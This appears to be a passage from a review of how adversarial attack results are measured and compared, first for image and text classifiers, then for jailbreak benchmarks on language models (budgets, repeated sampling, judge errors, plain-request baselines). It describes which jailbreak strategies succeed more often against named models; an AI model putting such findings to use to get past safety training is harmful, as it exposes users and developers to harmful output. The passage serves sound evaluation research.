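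McNemar's test uses the same idea. If two attacks are equally good, each image on which they disagree is like a coin toss. A split as uneven as 97 to 50 would then be very unlikely, and one at least as uneven as 259 to 212 would occur about 3% of the time.

The test can also settle some cases without the missing numbers. In the untargeted ImageNet test, GuidedRay solved five more images than RayS out of 1,000. The strongest case for GuidedRay would be that the two attacks disagreed on only five images and GuidedRay solved all five. The chance of five coin tosses all landing the same way is 1 in 16, or about 6%, so even this case would not meet the usual 5% standard.

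Authors can apply the same approach to distances and query counts by taking the difference for each image. Readers can do this only if the paper reports the result for each image.

Of the five papers in the table, only the one by Djilani and colleagues reports a measure of variation for its main results. Zheng and colleagues report one for a separate test with five image sets. Yuan and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues report neither intervals nor the spread across random seeds for their main results.

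A published standard deviation may also leave out the uncertainty from choosing the test images. Djilani and colleagues report 89.56% ± 0.09 for the attack TREMBA on an ordinary ResNet-50. With 5,000 images, the choice of images alone would give a standard error of about 0.43 points. MI-FGSM, an attack with no random choices, has a deviation of 0.00 against every defended model in two of the paper's tables. The deviations therefore seem to cover only repeated runs on the same images.

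### Targets that are too easy or too hard

Success rates can't distinguish between attacks when nearly all attempts succeed. In Liu and colleagues' ImageNet test, RayS, ADBA and both versions of DPAttack all reached 100% within 5,000 queries, but their success rates within 50 queries ranged from 16.5% to 55.0%. A smaller query budget or a more resistant model can reveal such differences.

Djilani and colleagues argue that black-box attacks look stronger than they are because researchers mostly test them on undefended models. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained on adversarial examples. They also tested larger defended models, including Swin-L, the most resistant single model in their selection. These are the untargeted success rates at ε = 4/255:

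| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Defended ResNet-50 | Defended Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 90.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| SignFlip | 40% or less | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Square Attack | over 40% | 16.1% | 8.7% |

The first three attacks use surrogates. SignFlip, which uses only labels, was far behind them on the ordinary ResNet-50 but slightly ahead on both defended models. Someone who tested only the ordinary model would have dismissed SignFlip as a weak baseline.

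Much of the change in ranking on defended models, however, comes from how well the surrogates match the target. The surrogates in this test were ordinary models, which matched the defended targets poorly. When Djilani and colleagues added defended surrogates, BASES's success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, above both SignFlip and Square Attack. Against the ordinary ResNet-50, defended surrogates reduced its success rate from 81.1% to 17.9%. A test on defended models should therefore give surrogate attacks suitable surrogates.

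Attacks are also hard to compare on a very resistant target, because all the success rates end up near zero. Against ConvNeXt-L, another large defended model, TREMBA succeeded on 1.47% of images and SignFlip on 1.42%. With 5,000 images, the 95% interval for each is about 0.3 points either way, so the 0.05-point difference doesn't show which is better. The most informative targets are those where the baselines succeed fairly often but not close to 100% of the time.

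### Measuring attacks on text

Hard-label attacks on text face the same reporting problems, but they measure distance differently. An attacker can't change a word by 0.01, so the usual method is to replace whole words with synonyms until the classifier's label changes. Guo and colleagues use four measures of the change:

- the share of words that differ from the original;
- semantic similarity, the cosine similarity between vectors that a language model computes for the two texts;
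- the increase in grammatical errors; and
- perplexity, which measures how unlikely the altered text seems to the language model GPT-2.

Guo and colleagues' attack, LBA, starts with a text that the classifier already mislabels. It picks one of the changed positions at random and proposes another synonym there. It then estimates how promising the new text is from its quality and from how often changes at that position have appeared in earlier successes, and queries the classifier only if the text passes a partly random test. LBA is an iterative attack rather than best-of-N because earlier answers influence later queries, although they call it a sampling method.

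All five label-only attacks in the paper start with the same random word replacement, and its queries count towards the budget. Their success rates are therefore identical. For example, with a budget of 50 queries, each attack succeeds 90.66% of the time on MR, a set of short film reviews. The attacks differ only in how much they then improve the text. LBA changed 14.0% of the words on average, compared with 21.6% for Texthoaxer, the best label-only baseline.

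The shared start makes this comparison cleaner, because each average covers texts on which every method succeeded. But it can't measure the benefit of a better start. A text version of DPAttack, for example, would lose the advantage of its starting direction.

LBA has another advantage that the shared start does not remove. It scores its proposals by a weighted sum of the same four measures that the paper uses to rank the attacks, whereas earlier label-only methods focus mainly on semantic similarity. On that measure, LBA's lead on MR almost disappears with 150 queries (0.8741 against 0.8735 for HQA-Attack).

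Guo and colleagues therefore add measures that LBA does not optimize. They asked GPT-4o to label the altered texts to check whether the original meaning was preserved. On MR, it gave the original label to 66.2% of LBA's texts and 66.1% of Texthoaxer's, compared with 91.5% of unaltered reviews. Ten volunteers also labelled 50 altered MR reviews for each attack. They agreed with the original label 70.4% of the time for LBA and 67.5% for LeapAttack, the best baseline, a gap equivalent to about one and a half of the 50 reviews. These results also suggest that many of the "successes" on MR changed the review's meaning, in which case the classifier may have been right to change its label.

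### Baselines that see confidence scores

Guo and colleagues also include two baselines that use confidence scores, Textbugger and Textfooler. With 50 queries on MR, Textbugger succeeded on 32.6% of texts and Textfooler on 13.7%, compared with 90.7% for the label-only attacks. The set-up explains much of why the baselines did so much worse despite having more information.

The paper bases its query budgets on the number of queries Textfooler normally needs, and the smallest budget is only about 40–55% of that number. Textfooler changes words one at a time, in order of importance, and stops when the label changes. The label-only attacks can replace many words at the start and restore them later. The paper sets no limit on the number of changed words, so a text with a third of its words replaced counts as a full success.

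The score-based attacks look better on the quality measures for the opposite reason. On AG, a set of news articles, Textfooler changed 6.3% of the words with 100 queries, while LBA changed 14.3%. But Textfooler succeeded on 16.1% of the texts and LBA on 78.0%, so Textfooler's average covers mostly easy texts. Guo and colleagues therefore exclude from the quality comparison any method whose success rate is more than 20 points below the others.

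This rule removes the worst cases, but part of the problem remains. On YELP, a set of customer reviews, Textfooler succeeded on 80.1% of texts with 600 queries, just close enough to the label-only attacks' 99.6% to stay in the comparison. Its average still leaves out the fifth of texts it failed on. LBA changed fewer words even so (6.6% against 8.3%), so its lead there is convincing. Where a score-based attack has the smaller average change, one could compare the methods on texts that both fooled, or plot the share of all texts each method fooled with at most a given share of words changed.

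### What a table must state

For a reader to redo a comparison of hard-label attacks, the table or its caption should give:

- the identifiers of the test inputs, and whether the authors removed those that the model already got wrong;
- the exact model weights and input size;
- the goal and, for targeted attacks, the target label and starting image for each input;
- the norm and threshold, and whether an attack stops when it reaches the threshold;
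- the query budget, which queries count towards it, and the settings of each attack;
- any scores, surrogates or extra pictures that an attack could use;
- which inputs each average covers and how it treats failures; and
- the number of runs, the random seeds and a link to the results for each input.

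## The same problem in tests of language models

Developers test a language model's safety by giving it a fixed list of harmful requests and trying to make it comply. A jailbreak is a procedure that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Its success rate is usually the share of requests for which at least one answer counts as a success.

Jailbreak methods, like hard-label attacks, differ in how they use their attempts. Some make one attempt per request. Others sample repeatedly, which can work even with identical prompts because a model's output is normally partly random. Iterative methods revise the prompt after each answer, often using a second language model.

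Checking whether an attack succeeded is harder with language models than with image classifiers. An image classifier returns a label, which either matches the goal or doesn't. A written answer needs a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether the tested model complied. Judges are sometimes wrong, and the chance of at least one wrong verdict grows with the number of tries.

### One budget of calls for every method

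*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 methods under shared budgets of up to 100 calls per request. A call is one answer from the tested model. Refusals and warm-up runs count toward the budget, and a batch of ten answers counts as ten calls. Each run stops at the first answer the judge accepts.

One comparison used 200 requests from the HarmBench test set on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Within 5 calls, the search method TAP succeeded on 60.5% of the requests and repeated sampling (Best-of-N) on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, TAP succeeded on 91.5% and sampling on 96.0%.

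TAP's lead at 5 calls is more certain than sampling's lead at 100. The 5-call gap is 34 requests. By McNemar's test, chance would produce a gap at least that large less than 2% of the time, even if the two methods disagreed on as many requests as possible. The 100-call gap is nine requests, and if the methods never failed on the same request, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 11% of the time. He and colleagues also warn against reading much into small differences at a single budget.

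The same reversal appears in their averages over five models, with 100 requests from another test set, JailbreakBench:

| Calls | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 9.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 36.4% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 45.2% | 38.4% | 33.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 71.6% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 54.4% |

PAIR, another iterative method, ranks second of these four at 5 calls and last at 100. A method called ReNeLLM ranks first at every budget.

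Results for individual models differed widely from these averages. After 100 calls on HarmBench, TAP was far ahead of sampling on GPT-4o (85.0% against 54.5%) and far behind on gpt-oss-120b (22.5% against 71.0%). On three newer closed models, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sampling averaged 7.0% and TAP 35.0% after 20 calls. That test used a different judge and stopped there, so it doesn't show whether sampling would have caught up with more calls.

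Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a similar reversal between 1 and 15 tries. They explain it by how the chance of success varies across requests, using the same Beta distribution that Tironi and colleagues applied to exam questions. With α as the parameter that sets how fast failures shrink, this gives, for large N,

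failures after N tries ≈ failures after n tries × (n/N)^α.

Suppose method A fails on 30% of requests after 100 tries and has α = 0.4, while method B fails on 25% and has α = 0.1. After 1,000 tries, A fails on about 12% and B on about 20%, so A now succeeds more often. Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler estimate. Their formula assumes independent tries, so it doesn't suit methods that use earlier answers to choose the next try.

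### How the attempts are arranged

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared an iterative rewriting method with DeepInception, which uses a fixed prompt. They tested both on the model Vicuna-7B with 50 requests, under two sets of rules:

| Rules | Rewriting | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) | 32% (one answer) |
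| Revised | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) | 66% (five answers) |

Rewriting went from a 32-point lead to a 50-point deficit. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the number of answers and the number of separate searches both changed for the rewriting method, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the smaller budget. They also ran it only once and don't claim statistical significance.

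The original rules compared the best of five searches with a single try. If each search had a 16% chance of success on every request, five independent searches would succeed on 58% of requests, which is close to the observed 64%. Restarts could therefore explain most of the rewriting method's original result.

Even the revised rules did not equalize the number of calls to the tested model, because the rewriting method also uses that model to rewrite prompts and check for refusals. Under the counting rule of He and colleagues, those calls would also count towards the budget.

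### Rates that answer different questions

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of success rates are meaningless even if every rate is accurate. A success rate estimates an underlying probability, and two estimates are comparable only if those probabilities measure the same thing. Their example is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, which would be unfair however many patients it included.

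Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison on Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89%, and GCG, a white-box method, had 31%. Generation Exploitation drew 392 answers per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. GCG ran for 500 optimization steps but then drew only one answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. They suggest drawing 392 answers for GCG too, using prompts from different steps of its optimization.

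One can fairly defend the 89% as a realistic measure of risk, because an attacker who can draw 392 answers will do so. But that argument does not support the claim that Generation Exploitation is the better method.

Chouldechova and colleagues also measured success rates at different temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's word choice is. At all but the highest temperatures, the success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20%, while the rate for the best of 49 answers rose with temperature.

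As with restarts of an image attack, extra tries help only on requests that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others. Repeated sampling can turn such a small chance per try into a much larger chance of at least one success.

### The plain request as a baseline

If a method gets 100 tries, some of its successes may come from the number of tries alone. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by sending 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, at a common default temperature of 0.8. With one answer per request, none had succeeded under any of their three judges. With 100 answers, the success rates were:

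| Judge | Requests with a success |
|---|---|
| Keyword check | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written scoring rules | 50% |

The keyword check counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, even if the text is incoherent. An informal manual review put the success rate at about 42%, closest to the result from Qwen3.

On one model, a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 tries each, reported success rates of 88% for the best method and less than 60% for most of the others. It tried the plain requests only once each and succeeded on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent 160 plain requests to the same model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and succeeded on 83%.

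The 83% and 88% come from different judges, so they show only that the plain request is a strong baseline. Both may also overstate the danger. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten of the "harmful" requests, all from one category, and found only one whose answer would clearly break the policy it was meant to test.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the plain request both with a single answer and with the same settings and number of answers as the jailbreak method. The difference in results between the method and the repeated plain request then shows how much the method's prompts add.

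This baseline works only if the model's answers vary. He et al. set the temperature to zero, where a model should nearly always give the same answer, though answers from commercial services may still vary. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each at temperature zero. The answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

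### Selecting the judge's errors

If a method counts a request as a success when the judge accepts any of its answers, sampling more answers makes a false success more likely. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers. For a model that never complies, the false success rate is 1% with one answer per request and, by the best-of-N formula, 39.5% with 50. This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent, and the effect would be smaller if they were concentrated on a few requests.

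A shared budget gives every method the same number of chances to benefit from a mistake, but the judge may misread one method's answers more often than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues show that equal accuracy does not prevent this. In their example, two models each comply with half of the requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time for both. For model A, it accepts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures. For model B, it accepts 76% and 16%. The reported success rates are then

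- model A: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 60%
- model B: 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 46%

The same can happen with two methods on one model, so Chouldechova and colleagues want papers to report the judge's errors separately for each method and model. In the main test by Nguyen and colleagues, one of the eight methods ranked first under the keyword check, with 96.0%, and last with Qwen3 as the judge, with 2.7%. They reviewed 50 of the answers it got from Vicuna and found that 31 merely restated the request.

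*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) checked judges against human ratings of 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had accepted as harmful. Human raters agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but it also reports that the harmless end of the rating scale has the most answers.) This figure doesn't apply to safety tests in general, because the answers came from a particular mix of methods, including one that tried up to 10,000 times per request. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were on average only slightly better than a coin flip.

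Schwinn and colleagues conclude that best-of-N sampling benefits disproportionately from such errors. They correct success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that are real successes.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, reports that repeated sampling was still much more effective than single tries after a correction for false acceptances. The correction also often lowered its success rate less. This is because most successful runs contained several accepted answers. If each accepted answer has a 60% chance of being a real success and errors are independent, a request with three accepted answers has a 94% chance of at least one real success.

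The damage from judge errors depends partly on when a run stops. In the work of He and colleagues, each run stops at the first answer the judge accepts, so every success rests on a single verdict. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several accepted answers for each request.

Iterative methods can also exploit a judge when its verdicts guide the search, because the search may find answers that the judge accepts but that don't comply with the request. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen3 both guided PAIR and scored its final answers, and they recommend using a separate judge for the final score where possible.

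### Calls, computation or published settings

Researchers disagree about what to hold equal when comparing attacks on language models, as they do for image attacks. He et al. prefer to match the number of calls to the tested model because every method without access to the model's internals needs them, anyone can count them, and providers may limit or suspend accounts that send suspicious requests. They acknowledge that the number of calls doesn't reflect the length of the answers, the price, or the work of writing prompts by hand.

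Calls to a helper model also need to be counted separately. To reach a 60% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed a budget of one call to the tested model and an average of 17.5 calls to its helper, while PAIR needed a budget of 13 calls to the tested model and an average of 7.1 to its helper. Which method is more efficient depends on which calls are more limited, so He and colleagues report the two numbers separately.

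Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, do combine the costs, by counting all the arithmetic operations that an attack uses. Running a model once takes about

2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

operations, where tokens are the words or word pieces that the model processes. A gradient calculation costs about twice as much again. Unlike running time, this count doesn't depend on the hardware.

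The ranking can change under this rule. On one version of the model Tulu 3, PAIR succeeded on 75% of requests within ten queries, compared with 67% for a method that draws its prompts independently. But PAIR needed about twice as much computation as the other method to reach a 50% success rate (79.9 trillion operations versus 40.9 trillion).

Generation Exploitation had far more answers to choose from than GCG, but GCG probably used far more computation to reach its 31%. Based on typical figures from Ehghaghi and colleagues, 500 GCG steps take roughly 40 to 110 times as much computation as generating 392 answers.

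This rule has two problems. Outsiders usually can't calculate the operations for a closed model, as He and colleagues point out. The total also includes the judge, which a real attacker may not need. In the test on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the judge had 8 billion, so more than 90% of the operations counted for the independent method came from judging its answers.

A benchmark can also leave each method at its published settings. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Jailbreak Foundry* with 30 methods, ten models and one judge. This avoids weakening a method by giving it a budget it wasn't designed for, but the methods still differ in how many tries they get. They also used AI agents to rebuild every method, and the results differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average.

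On GPT-5.1, sampling methods had an average success rate of 50.9%, compared with 26.8% for methods that use the model's feedback. On GPT-4, sampling methods averaged 45.0% and feedback methods 71.5%. Fang and colleagues suggest that feedback helps more on some models than on others. But their sampling group has only five methods, and two of these are variants of the same attack, with success rates of 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. The other three average about 23.5%, less than the feedback methods, so the GPT-5.1 result is weak evidence about sampling in general.

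### Success that must repeat

Monteuuis and colleagues change the definition of success instead of the budget, counting a prompt as successful only if the judge returns a verdict of "harmful" ten times in a row. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict, but PAIR still had a higher success rate than TAP, and TAP a higher one than best-of-N sampling. The precision of these figures is unclear because the paper reports ten test prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.

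Requiring repeated success measures how reliably a prompt works, while best-of-N measures whether at least one try succeeds. A prompt that works half the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries and almost never succeed in all ten. Repeated success matters to someone who needs a prompt to work reliably. If one harmful answer is enough to cause damage, the chance of at least one success is the better measure.

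Repeating the judgment also does not correct every kind of error. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, requiring ten verdicts instead of one did not change the success rates. A judge that always makes the same mistake about an answer would accept it all ten times.
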